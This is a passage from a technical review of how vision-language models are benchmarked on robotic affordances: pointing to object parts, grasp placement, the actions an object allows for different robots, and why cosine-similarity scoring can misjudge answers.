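NVIDIA suggests that Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL did well on *Point-It-Out* because their training included many examples of locations in images. Hao and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the same model before and after such training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 870,000 images with two million questions and answers. About 46,000 of the images had labelled parts, covering 200 kinds of part on 75 kinds of object. GPT-4o wrote questions about these images, such as which part of a knife a person should hold to cut safely.

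Accuracy on parts rose from 8.3% to 63.1%. Some of that gain may come from learning to write coordinates in the expected format, but probably not all of it. RoboPoint, which was already trained to point at objects and free space, reached only 35.0% on parts. RoboPoint is a different model, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that training on examples of parts does more than teach the format.

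Specialised models still had the advantage in 2026. *RoboPIN* (2026) reported in June that GPT-5 scored 30.0 on RoboAfford, while Embodied-R1, with only three billion parameters, scored 67.2 and MiMo-Embodied, with seven billion, scored 69.8.

Specialised training helps with masks as well. The ReasonAff benchmark requires a model to work out the relevant part from an indirect instruction. *SpatialAfford* (August 2026) reports an average IoU of 74.9 out of 100 on it. Affordance-R1, an earlier model trained for affordances, scored 67.4, and VisionReasoner, a more general image-reasoning model, scored 63.0.

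Hao and colleagues also tried four of the models on a real robot, using a depth camera and a separate grasp planner. The robot made ten attempts at each of seven tasks. It succeeded in 61.4% of attempts with RoboAfford-Qwen++, 35.7% with RoboPoint, 11.4% with GPT-4o and 5.7% with the original Qwen2.5-VL. The models ranked in the same order on the benchmark. Opening the drawer was the hardest task for RoboAfford-Qwen++, which succeeded four times out of ten. RoboPoint succeeded once, and the other two never did.

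A model may also be able to find the right place without choosing it as its answer. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a model's usual answer and eight more sampled from the same model with some randomness. Each point was drawn on its own copy of the camera image, and a separate model estimated the probability that the point was correct. The system replaced the usual answer only when that answer scored poorly and an alternative scored clearly better.

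In their November 2026 results, this significantly improved three Qwen models on a combination of *Point-It-Out* and Part-Afford, a set of 2,000 questions about graspable parts. The models needed no further training, so their samples must often have included a correct point that their usual answer missed. Recognising a good location seems easier than producing one, as with the proposals and checks that Ji and colleagues studied.

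### Placing both fingers

To capture the gripper's angle and width as well as its position, Bhat, Kim and colleagues, in *BOP-Ask*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, ask for five points in the image: the centre of the grasp, the base of each finger and the tip of each finger. The error is the average distance between the predicted and true points, divided by the width of the gripper:

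NCE = (1/5) · Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̂ᵢ‖ / d

Here pᵢ and p̂ᵢ are the true and predicted positions of point i, and d is the gripper's width. A normalised coordinate error (NCE) of 1 means the predicted points are off by one gripper width on average.

The main test set has 688 questions about cluttered tabletops, roughly 120 of them about grasps. More than 40 people answered the questions by drawing on the images, which gives a human score for comparison.

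| Who answered | Grasp error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| People | 1.1 |
| Molmo (72B) | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 3.1 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 4.2 |
| NVILA (15B) | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | No valid answer |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), trained on BOP-Ask | 1.5 |
| NVILA (15B), trained on BOP-Ask | 1.4 |

A model's understanding of spatial relations may be a poor guide to where it would put a gripper. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, correctly answered 84.2% of yes-or-no questions about relations such as "left of", against 84.9% for people, and slightly outscored people on which of two objects was closer. But its grasps were off by more than four gripper widths.

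The training images came from existing collections with precise 3D positions for every object. To test whether the benefit carried over to other images, Bhat and colleagues collected 15 photographs from different laboratories and wrote 240 questions about them. Training reduced the grasp error on these photographs from 3.6 to 1.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 4.2 to 1.1 for NVILA. That is encouraging, though 15 photographs can't represent much of the range of objects and rooms a robot might face. With a real arm, NVILA completed none of 15 pick-and-place tasks before the training and 10 afterwards.

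### Alternative answers and fixed guesses

The human error of 1.1 is probably due to people choosing good grasps that differed from the ones in the answer key, although some may also have found the five points awkward to draw. Someone who really missed by that much, more than the width of a gripper, would rarely pick anything up.

Many directions work well for grasping a round can, and a bowl can be held anywhere along its rim. Even a single grasp can be described in two ways, because a half-turn of the gripper swaps its left and right fingers. If the labels follow the gripper and its fingers are one gripper width apart, the swap moves four of the five points by that width, which adds an average error of 0.8 gripper widths.

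The same problem affects masks. If a cupboard door can be opened by its handle or its edge, an answer key that marks only the handle will count a usable answer as wrong. RoboAfford-Eval allows more than one mask per question, and some other benchmarks also accept several correct regions. A low score on a test with a single correct region is hard to interpret unless someone has checked whether the "wrong" answers would have worked.

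High scores can also mislead. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a program that always picks the centre of the image will sometimes hit the right part. If it hits 60 out of 100 drawer handles, a model that hits 65 has shown very little ability to find handles. A test therefore needs a constant baseline, which is the highest score a program can get by giving the same answer for every image. For heatmaps, that answer can be one fixed blob or the average of the training heatmaps.

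In a related test of eight models, none beat a constant answer when the question didn't name the part (Sattigeri, 2026, *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*). The published results for *Point-It-Out*, RoboAfford-Eval and BOP-Ask don't include a constant-answer baseline. Functional parts are small and the scenes are often cluttered, so a fixed point would probably score low on all three. But some general models also score low, and it would be useful to know whether Qwen2.5-VL's 8.3% on parts is better than a fixed guess.

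### The newest models

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models are general models adapted for "embodied reasoning", or reasoning about physical scenes and tasks. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes the September 2025 version as the most precise vision-language model for pointing, able to locate parts of objects as well as whole ones. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, the model averaged 62.8 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 60.6 for GPT-5 and 59.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only four of the 15 test pointing or placement, so the average is weak evidence of how well the model locates handles.

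Version 1.6 followed in April 2026. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report that it points better than both version 1.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. In their example, it located two hammers, a pair of scissors, a paintbrush and six pairs of pliers. It also marked no point for a requested wheelbarrow that wasn't in the picture, whereas version 1.5 had marked one. The example only shows the model locating whole objects, and a robot would also need to know where to hold them.

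The current version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out on 30 July 2026, and Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, lists pointing among its abilities. The figures in Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) are for video. The model was 57.4% accurate at judging how far a task had progressed and 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when something happened. Hansen and Xu give no figure for pointing to parts, so it is hard to tell how much the models have improved at this since version 1.5.

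In the most recent comparison of general models, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (October 2026), Huang, Zhao and colleagues gave ten models 70 affordance questions from three existing collections: UMD's hand tools, RAGNet and ReasonAff. Each model drew a box around the relevant region and, in a separate run, traced its outline as a polygon. The table gives the average IoU with the correct mask.

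| Model | Box | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.356 | 0.441 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.311 | 0.397 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.284 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.272 | 0.307 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.264 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.251 | 0.291 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.217 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Nine of the ten scored higher with outlines, as expected, since many parts aren't rectangular. Unlike the box scores in *Point-It-Out*, these aren't adjusted for shape, so even a perfect box would usually score below 1. Gemini 4 Argon also did much better on UMD's tools than on the other two collections, which show objects in busier scenes.

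The individual cases are more informative than the averages. Huang and colleagues show four models' answers to one question about pulling. All four chose the handle, but their IoU was only between 0.096 and 0.140 because their outlines covered too little of it. The 40-pixel patch on the mug's handle had the same problem. A robot might well have succeeded with any of the four answers. Similarly, Qwen 3.5 397B gave a correct point with a poor box in 96 of 350 attempts, and got both right in only 18.

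The opposite error, a good box with a misplaced point, is worse for a robot that aims at a point. When Gemini 4 Argon was asked where to grasp a pair of scissors, its box had a high IoU of 0.784, but its point missed the correct mask. It made the same mistake in four of five runs. Huang and colleagues don't explain the miss, but a point in the open middle of a finger loop would be inside the box and off the mask, with nothing there to grip.

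The strongest models sometimes choose the wrong object. In a RAGNet scene that called for two hands, Claude Opus 5.5 outlined the right object almost perfectly (IoU 0.942), but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash outlined other objects and scored zero.

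## Can models say which actions an object allows, and for which robot?

In the pointing tests, a model received an action or a purpose and had to point to a place. A robot that plans its own work also has to do the reverse, starting with an object and working out which actions it allows and whether the robot can perform them. In most tests of this ability, the model replies in words and software compares the reply with a list that people wrote in advance. A low score may mean that the model doesn't know what the object allows, or only that its wording or choice of actions differs from the list.

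### Affordances from text alone

*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is an early test that uses no pictures in its basic form. It contains 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object mentioned in it. Trained annotators judged whether a person could perform each of 15 actions on the object, such as lifting, throwing or sitting on it. Context matters because a person can roll an apple but not an apple logo.

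The models of the time did poorly. GPT-3.5 scored 0.41 and Falcon-40B, the best of the text generators when given no examples, scored 0.43, compared with 0.18 for random guessing. Three people without training in the task were right about 88% of the time, though they may have been scored differently. For the models, an action counted as correct only if the model rated it above every action the annotators had ruled out. With yes-or-no answers, one wrong "yes" would make every right "yes" for that object count as wrong, which may be why two models scored below chance.

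Some mistakes came from the words in an object's name. For example, one model's top suggestion for "table salt" was to sit on it. The annotators also had difficulties, and some asked whether "throw" applied to kittens. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this test, but it is still hard to decide which actions to list for an object.

### What PAC Bench asks

*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tested vision-language models on three things a robot should know before it moves: an object's properties, its affordances and the constraints on using it. Properties include the object's weight and whether it is sealed. Constraints are circumstances that prevent a particular action. For example, a robot can't put food on a plate that is upside down.

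The two main sources of pictures were 679 web photographs of about 115 kinds of household object and a set of 68 tabletop scenes. A camera on the head of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and another camera to one side photographed the tabletop scenes. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, all from 2025 or earlier.

At least two people labelled the properties in each image, and the models chose from a few options. Llama 4 Maverick had the best average over the six properties in the main results, at 49.4%.

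The affordance labels were less well supported. One person listed up to three common affordances for each kind of object. For a chair, these were sitting on it, climbing on it and placing things on it. A language model then judged whether each reply contained at least one of the listed affordances, and whether it contained all of them.

### Matching one person's list

Llama 4 Scout did best at naming at least one listed affordance, averaging 40.9%. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5%, lower than the 24.2% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 11B. When a reply had to include every label, almost all the scores fell to zero. Of about 2,000 combinations of model and object, four produced complete matches: Llama 4 Scout on the bowl, Gemini 2.5 Pro on cabinetry, Qwen2.5-VL on scissors and GPT-4.1 on stairs.

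The drop is roughly what you would expect from the scores on the easier measure. Suppose an object has three labels and a model includes each of them one time in six, independently of the others. The chance of including at least one is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, while the chance of including all three is (1/6)³, or 0.5%. Gundawar and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models may know an object's main use but generally lack a full understanding of its functions, but the near-zero scores add little evidence beyond the scores on the easier measure.

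Models rarely matched even one label. No model got credit for a fork, a spoon, a kettle or a toaster. Only four models got credit for a drawer, and GPT-4.1 wasn't among them. GPT-4.1 can probably name at least one thing to do with a drawer, so the scoring may have missed valid answers.

The labels are a more likely cause. "Hold" was the most common label for the web photographs. If the annotator had labeled a fork "hold" and the model replied that a person can spear and lift food with it, the judge might well have found no match. For the robot's tabletop scenes, the most common label was "act as weight", and others included "add thickness" and "scrape things". Few people would give those answers if asked what a household object was for.

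A few objects can also strongly affect the averages, because each category of object counts equally however many objects it contains. Nearly half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 24.4% comes from two categories with one object each, adhesive tape and an organ.

The models may not have needed the pictures, either. Gundawar and colleagues print only one affordance prompt, which they wrote for a set of simulated kitchen objects. In it, they name the object and ask for everything a person could use it for. If they used the same prompt with the web photographs, a model could have answered from the name alone.

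A simple check would be to have a second person list affordances for the same objects and have the same judge score that list. If the second person also scored 40%, the models' scores would not suggest that they do worse than people. Gundawar and colleagues acknowledge that using one annotator per object is a limitation and plan to add more.

*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (2025) does compare models with people, using A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. The questions cover "constitutive" affordances, which roughly follow from what an object is, and "transformative" ones, which depend on circumstances. All 17 models scored well below people, and the gap was widest on transformative affordances. This makes it less likely that PAC Bench's labels explain the whole shortfall there, although the two benchmarks ask different questions.

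### Scores of exactly zero

Some PAC Bench scores are too low to result from a lack of knowledge alone. For density in the web photographs, 61% of the labels were "high" and 37% were "low". A model that always answered "low" would have scored about 37%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.0%. To score that low with valid answers, it would have had to avoid the right answer every time or keep choosing "variable", a third option that was almost never correct. On the robot's photographs, the same model scored 52.7% for density.

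The question of whether an object is consumable has the same problem. About 93% of the web photographs were labelled "non-consumable", so a model that always gave that answer would score about 93%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4%, GPT-4.1 scored 5.3% and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.2%. GPT-4.1 can surely classify a wardrobe as non-consumable, so its low score probably has another cause.

The format of the answers could explain these results. The prompt told models to reply with only one of the options, but it printed each option with synonyms, such as "Light: Featherweight, Lightweight". If the scoring software required an exact match, it might have marked a model wrong for replying with a synonym or adding a sentence of explanation. Gundawar and colleagues also describe the box drawn around each object as yellow in one place and red in another, and the prompt asks about the object in the red box.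 If the boxes were yellow, a model that read the image correctly might have replied that it couldn't see a red one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on affordance questions about the robot's tabletop scenes, whether it was given the front view, the side view or both. Gundawar and colleagues suggest that knowledge from web images may not transfer well to a robot's view. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, scored between 52.9% and 57.4% on the same scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered questions about object properties in the robot's photographs with up to 64% accuracy, so it could evidently process the images.

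Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that was right one time in ten would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing all 68 scenes. Empty or truncated replies seem more likely, though someone would have to read the saved replies to be sure.

### Recognising what prevents an action

The constraint questions are closer to what a robot must determine just before it moves. Gundawar and colleagues built ten simulated scenes for each of four constraints and rendered every scene from three viewpoints, for 30 images per constraint. Each model received a request and had to say whether anything prevented it from being carried out. A language model then checked whether the reply made one particular point. The 17 sets of results include two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

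| Constraint | Request | Point the reply had to make | Best result | Sets of results with no correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size mismatch | Put the blue object inside the brown box | The task is impossible | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 of 30 | 14 of 17 |
| Occlusion | Pick up the red object at the bottom of the stack | The object on top might fall | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18 of 30 | 3 of 17 |
| Stability | Pick up the green object at the top of the stack | The object on top might fall | Qwen 3, 19 of 30 | 7 of 17 |
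| Reachability | Pick up the red object at the edge | The object is out of reach | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 of 30 | 9 of 17 |

The size-mismatch result looks like a real weakness. The image shows whether the block fits in the box, and the models were asked directly whether the task was possible, but only three ever answered that it wasn't. A cautious reply such as "check that the block is small enough" would presumably have been marked wrong, but it wouldn't help a robot much either.

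The reachability result is harder to interpret because the printed prompt doesn't describe an arm, and only some arms can reach a block at the edge of a table. A model's reply of "yes, you can pick it up" might have referred to a person's reach.

The best stability result, from Qwen 3, probably has little to do with vision. The version Gundawar and colleagues list, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a text-only model, so it presumably answered from the wording of the request. Its scores for the three viewpoints were 3, 8 and 8 out of 10. If a model that can't see the images varies that much, the differences between viewpoints for other models may also be partly noise. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9 of the 10 occlusion scenes right from the front but only 3 from the robot's position, a drop that Gundawar and colleagues attribute to the change of viewpoint.

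They also asked about real scenes in front of the humanoid robot, such as whether it could put a ball into an upside-down pen holder. The main text reports 2,727 questions, but the appendix gives 53, and the published scores are consistent with 53. GPT-4.1 Mini had the best score, answering 13 questions correctly (24.5%) from the side view.

The correct answer to all 53 questions was "no", followed by a reason. In 14 of them, the reason was that a cube wouldn't balance on a pyramid. A program that gave that answer every time would have scored 26.4% and beaten every model. Because the test contains no possible tasks, it also can't show whether a model would wrongly refuse one.

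### Seven robots

PAC Bench tests knowledge of objects without tying it to a particular robot, and a label such as "sittable" is more relevant to a person than to a gripper. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) varied the robot as well as the object.

The study used 100 objects from homes, warehouses, building sites and litter collection, including a book, a metal rod and a pebble. Fourteen appear in videos that real robots recorded in an indoor arena. Google's video generator Veo 3 produced most of the material for the other 86, from the viewpoint of a small robot. People labelled 774 appearances of these objects with the actions each robot could perform. Average scores on the real and generated material differed by about 0.05.

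Six of the robots are cylinders 30 cm wide and 50 cm high, each with one tool for scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. They are imagined versions of a real research robot called DOTS. No one had built the tools, so the labels record what people judged possible.

Each prompt described the robot in a few sentences. The scooping robot, for example, could scoop objects from the ground if they weighed less than 1 kg and were no wider than 30 cm. The humanoid, included for comparison, had two arms, two legs and "the same capabilities as a human". Its labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting.

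Jones and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were current in September 2025. They gave each model a video frame or picture, and the model named the actions available to the robot in its own words and listed the objects that allowed each action. They ran every test five times.

Because the models could use any words in their labels, the software had to check whether two labels meant the same thing. It converted each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It counted two labels as a match if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, was above 0.45. Jones and colleagues chose this threshold after looking at a sample of typical answers.

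The software matched the actions first, then compared objects only under the actions that matched. A model got no credit for a ball it listed under an unmatched action.

The score was F1, which combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects the model correctly listed, FP the number it listed wrongly and FN the number it wrongly left out. Suppose a robot can push 20 objects and the model lists eight of them and nothing else. It lists no object wrongly, but the 12 it leaves out lower its F1 to 16/(16 + 12), or 0.57.

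For the humanoid, Claude averaged 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. For the six other robots, Gemini did best, averaging 0.50. All three models made few false claims but left out many correct answers, which Jones and colleagues call a conservative bias. Scores were higher for food, litter and sports equipment than for construction items. The researchers suggest that the training data contains many pictures of people handling food and balls, and far fewer of robots on building sites.

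### Missed pushes

The humanoid's low scores came largely from pushing. All three models were fairly good at predicting that it could pick things up, but they often left out pushing and listed other actions instead, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed animal. Those answers are correct for a robot with human abilities, but the label list contained only push, pick and lift, so the tennis ball counted as a missed push.

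That is weak evidence that the models ruled out pushing the ball for the humanoid. The humanoid could push the object in 736 of the 774 labelled appearances, so pushing is barely worth mentioning. A person asked what they could do with a tennis ball would probably also say "throw" before "push".

The models did better with the pushing robot. Jones and colleagues conclude that a concrete description of the robot helped to ground the models' reasoning. That may be so, but the description also includes a mechanism to "push objects larger and heavier than myself", so a model needed only to repeat the verb and list the objects in view.

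The label counts allow a rough estimate of the score a program would get if it knew the objects' names and marked every object as possible. The count for cutting is the published total minus the other counts.

| Robot | Appearances labelled possible, out of 774 | F1 for marking everything possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 735 | 0.97 |
| Picking | 533 | 0.82 |
| Collecting | 507 | 0.79 |
| Scooping | 499 | 0.78 |
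| Cutting | 253 | 0.49 |
| Lifting | 11 | 0.03 |

The program would average about 0.65 across the six robots, compared with Gemini's 0.50. For the humanoid, it would score about 0.97 on each of the three actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since they had to find and name the objects themselves. But a program that ignored the robot would do well on most of this test, so the average F1 is weak evidence about whether a model takes the robot's body into account.

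### False lifts and cuts

Lifting is the clearest test of that, because almost every correct answer is "no". The lifting robot can lift objects "vertically upwards" as long as it can get underneath them. It is a cylinder half a metre high, so it can't get underneath a ball on the floor. Only one of the 100 objects was ever high enough for the robot to lift, but Claude and GPT-5 often listed objects on the ground as liftable.

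Unlike the missed pushes, these are positive claims that the labels contradict. A robot that relied on them would drive into the ball. The quoted description omits that the lifting mechanism is on top of the robot, which might explain the errors. A model could have interpreted the mechanism as thin forks that slide under an object, like a forklift's. Even those forks couldn't lift every object, though, and a model could have left out the uncertain cases.

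Gemini made this mistake less often. It usually listed nothing, which was correct for nearly every object. But F1 doesn't count objects that a model correctly leaves out, so Gemini could be right about most objects for the lifting robot and still get a low score.

The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but all the models tended to include other things, such as a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. Jones and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand materials. But many golf balls have a plastic cover, many screwdrivers have a plastic handle, and some paint pots are plastic throughout. The models may have recognised the plastic without accounting for whether a cutter could get through the whole object, though the result for the robot would be much the same.

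### Asking about the robot directly

The most informative cases are objects that one robot can pick up and the other cannot. The humanoid could pick up 735 of the labelled appearances and the picking robot only 533, so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" for at least 202 of them. Claude's score for picking was much lower with the picking robot, which Jones and colleagues interpret as difficulty in generalising to another body. Scoring these cases separately would show whether Claude had become too cautious about everything or had failed to account for the picking robot's limits.

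Telling the model the robot's task may also help. In a preliminary trial on the real videos, adding a very simple task description raised the average scores for the six non-humanoid robots by 0.03 to 0.1.

Jones and colleagues also propose that people judge whether each answer is correct instead of comparing it with a fixed list, although this would take much more labour. A human judge would accept "throw" for the tennis ball and still reject "lift" for an object on the floor. But judging a model's answers wouldn't show whether it can correctly classify an action it never mentioned. Testing that would require a direct question, such as whether the humanoid can push the ball.

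## Why can similarity scores misjudge affordance answers?

Jones and colleagues used software that treated two action labels as equivalent if their cosine similarity was above 0.45. Scoring by similarity is convenient because models answer in their own words and one test can produce thousands of answers. But it only works if texts with similar embeddings describe similar actions. "Push" and "pull" appear in almost identical sentences, so their embeddings can be similar, but a robot that confuses them will push a closed drawer against its frame instead of opening it.

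### From a sentence to a match

An encoder is a neural network that turns a word, sentence or short passage into an embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase, so that the texts in each pair get similar lists. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that the kind of similarity an encoder learns depends entirely on this training. An encoder trained on paraphrases won't necessarily give a question and its correct answer similar lists, because the two use different words.

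Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the embeddings' lengths means only their directions matter. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

A cosine of −1 means that two embeddings point in opposite directions, but not that their sentences have opposite meanings. Sentences about pushing and pulling a drawer, for example, share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings tend to point in similar directions.

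Suppose the reference answer is "pull the drawer handle". The answer "push the drawer handle" shares three of its four words but gives the wrong action. The answer "slide it open by the bar" is right but shares only the word "the". If an encoder gave the wrong answer a hypothetical score of 0.85 and the right one 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 would accept both, 0.7 would accept only the wrong one, and 0.9 would reject both. Whenever a wrong answer outscores a right one, no threshold can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one.

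### Opposites that score as matches

Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, measured how sentence encoders respond to small changes in wording. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and wrote several versions of each, including one that replaced a verb or adjective with a synonym, one that replaced the same word with an antonym, and one that negated the main verb. For example, "boosted my self-esteem" became "increased my self-esteem" and "lowered my self-esteem". They then used 60 encoders to score how similar each version was to the original, and adjusted the scores for how similar each encoder rates random pairs of sentences.

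| Encoder | Training data | Synonym | Antonym | Negated verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM L6 | Questions and answers | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MiniLM L6 | Paraphrases | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| MiniLM L6 | 32 datasets of many kinds | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ST5-xxl | Questions and answers, plus sentence pairs labelled for contradiction | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

In the first and third rows, the negated sentence scored as more similar to the original than the sentence with a synonym did. Antonyms scored only 0.03 lower than synonyms on average, so an individual antonym could easily outscore an individual synonym.

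The first three rows show the same small type of encoder with different training, and Chiang and colleagues argue that the training data explains most of the variation. A sentence and its negation can both answer the same question, so training on question-and-answer pairs does little to teach an encoder to separate them. Pairs labelled as contradictions do encourage this separation, but they and similar pairs made up only 0.24% of the training data for the encoder in the third row.

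These figures are from 2023 and don't transfer directly to short action labels. The Reddit sentences averaged about 14 words, so one changed word may matter more in a four-word label. Because the scores are adjusted, they also aren't comparable to a raw threshold such as 0.45.

Newer encoders still have the problem, though the larger ones handle it better. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that general-purpose encoders averaged 58.6% on SemAntoNeg, a test that combines negations with antonyms, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), replacing a word with its antonym fooled encoders in 31% of cases.

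The problem can also be severe in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the SONAR encoder. Two long sentences about research grants, identical except that one included the extra words "very well", had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

There is also some evidence of the opposite error, a low score for a valid rewording. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in 20 standard test sets for encoders. Average scores fell on 18 of them, even though the paraphrases were meant to keep the meaning.

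*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of cosine thresholds in software agents, tested for both errors together. For each task, it compared ten opposites in similar words with ten agreements in different words. In 13 of 18 combinations of set-up and task, every opposite scored higher than every agreement. In those 13, any threshold low enough to accept one agreement would have accepted all ten opposites.

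The same audit also compared restatements with opposites that were no closer to the original wording. Reversing a decision changed the embedding more than restating it in 29 of these 36 comparisons. Embeddings seem to reflect the reversal, but a difference in wording can easily outweigh it.

According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), further training an encoder on contrasting sentences generated by a language model significantly improved its results on negation tests and barely changed its results on general ones. A robotics laboratory could try the same with pairs such as "push the handle" and "pull the handle", but it would still need to test the encoder on actions missing from the training pairs.

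### Farzulla's withdrawn percentage

Similarity scores can also be misused in ways that don't involve thresholds. In *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) audited an earlier version of the same study and withdrew its main claims.

The original study gave a Qwen model 479 photographs and seven prompts. Each prompt set a viewpoint or situation, such as being a chef, using a wheelchair or facing an urgent survival task, and the model listed objects in the photograph with their uses. The average cosine similarity between two answers about the same photograph was 0.415. The earlier version subtracted this from 1 and reported 58.5% "semantic drift", as if that were the share of the meaning that depended on context.

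The mean similarity of 0.415 was itself wrong because the software had embedded empty object lists as blank text, although the methods section said that the analysis excluded them. Of the 3,213 reports that the software could read, 363 contained an empty list, including 307 replies to the chef prompt. Encoders produce an embedding even for blank text, so the software calculated a similarity for all 9,244 pairs, including 2,037 in which at least one report was empty. The published averages imply that those pairs scored only about 0.08. Without them, the mean rose to 0.511.

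The empty lists also led to a false discovery in the earlier version. Farzulla had used a statistical method to look for patterns across the seven prompts and found one specific to the chef, which he named the "Culinary Manifold". About two thirds of the chef's entries in that analysis were blank, so the method had mostly found the embedding of an empty answer. The pattern became much weaker when the blanks were left out, and the revision drops the name and the interpretation.

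Farzulla withdrew the percentage instead of replacing 58.5% with 48.9%, because a cosine similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean that two texts share half their meaning. In a new experiment, answers to the same prompt with different random seeds had an average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) of about 0.3. The old method would have converted that to 30% context dependence, even though the context hadn't changed.

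Two answers can also have a low similarity score when both are correct, because one object can serve several purposes. For one photograph, the model described a dining table as a surface for meals, work or socialising when given a neutral prompt, and as a "barrier" when given the security professional's prompt.

### Roles, rewordings and reruns

Another flaw in the original prompts was that they changed the question as well as the viewpoint, so either change could have caused a different answer. The new experiment used 48 other photographs and four roles: an ordinary adult observer, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. Every prompt asked for exactly three visible objects and one plausible use for each. Farzulla wrote two versions of each prompt and ran each version with two random seeds, making 768 requests per model.

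This design makes it possible to compare the effect of the role with the effect of the wording. For each photograph, D_role is the average cosine distance between answers for different roles, with the same wording and seed. D_wording is the average distance between the two wordings, with the same role and seed. The main measure is the average difference over all photographs:

Δ = mean(D_role − D_wording)

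A positive value means changing the role altered the answer more than rewording the prompt did. A similar calculation compares the effect of changing the role with that of changing the seed. The analysis includes only photographs for which all 16 answers were usable.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs included | 37 | 32 |
| Distance between roles | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Distance between wordings | 0.300 | 0.311 |
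| Distance between seeds | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| Roles minus wordings (95% interval) | 0.0146 (−0.0003 to 0.0295) | −0.0266 (−0.0412 to −0.0121) |
| Roles minus seeds (95% interval) | 0.0205 (0.0095 to 0.0314) | −0.0569 (−0.0754 to −0.0384) |

For Qwen, changing the role had slightly more effect than running the same prompt again. The evidence that it had more effect than rewording the prompt is borderline. The interval in the table just includes zero, but the interval with a second encoder, 0.0016 to 0.0296, just excludes zero.

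For LLaVA, changing the role had less effect than rewording or rerunning the prompt. This may be because the comparisons between roles used the same seed, which can make two answers more alike. The experiment does not support the general claim that role matters more than wording.

This evidence comes from two small models, tested on fewer than 40 photographs each, and the roles were human. The control would still be useful in robotics. Rewording a humanoid's description might change a model's answers as much as replacing the humanoid with a wheeled robot, so different answers for the two robots would not alone show that the model has taken the robot's body into account.

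### Using human disagreement as a scale

Cosine distances are easier to interpret alongside the distances between different people's answers. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 40 photographs from 2,043 people and compared them with those from 18 vision-language models. The 15 tasks covered general knowledge, affordances, sensory experience, emotional response and predicting the future. In the three affordance tasks, people and models listed things one might do in the scene, explained to a blind person how to walk through it, and described where they might sit.

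For each photograph and task, the researchers calculated a human-calibrated cosine distance (HCD):

HCD = (d − LB) / (UB − LB)

Here d is the median cosine distance between the model's descriptions and the human ones. The lower bound, LB, is based on the distance between one person's description and the average of the other people's descriptions of the same photograph. The upper bound, UB, is based on the 95th percentile of the distances between human descriptions of different photographs.

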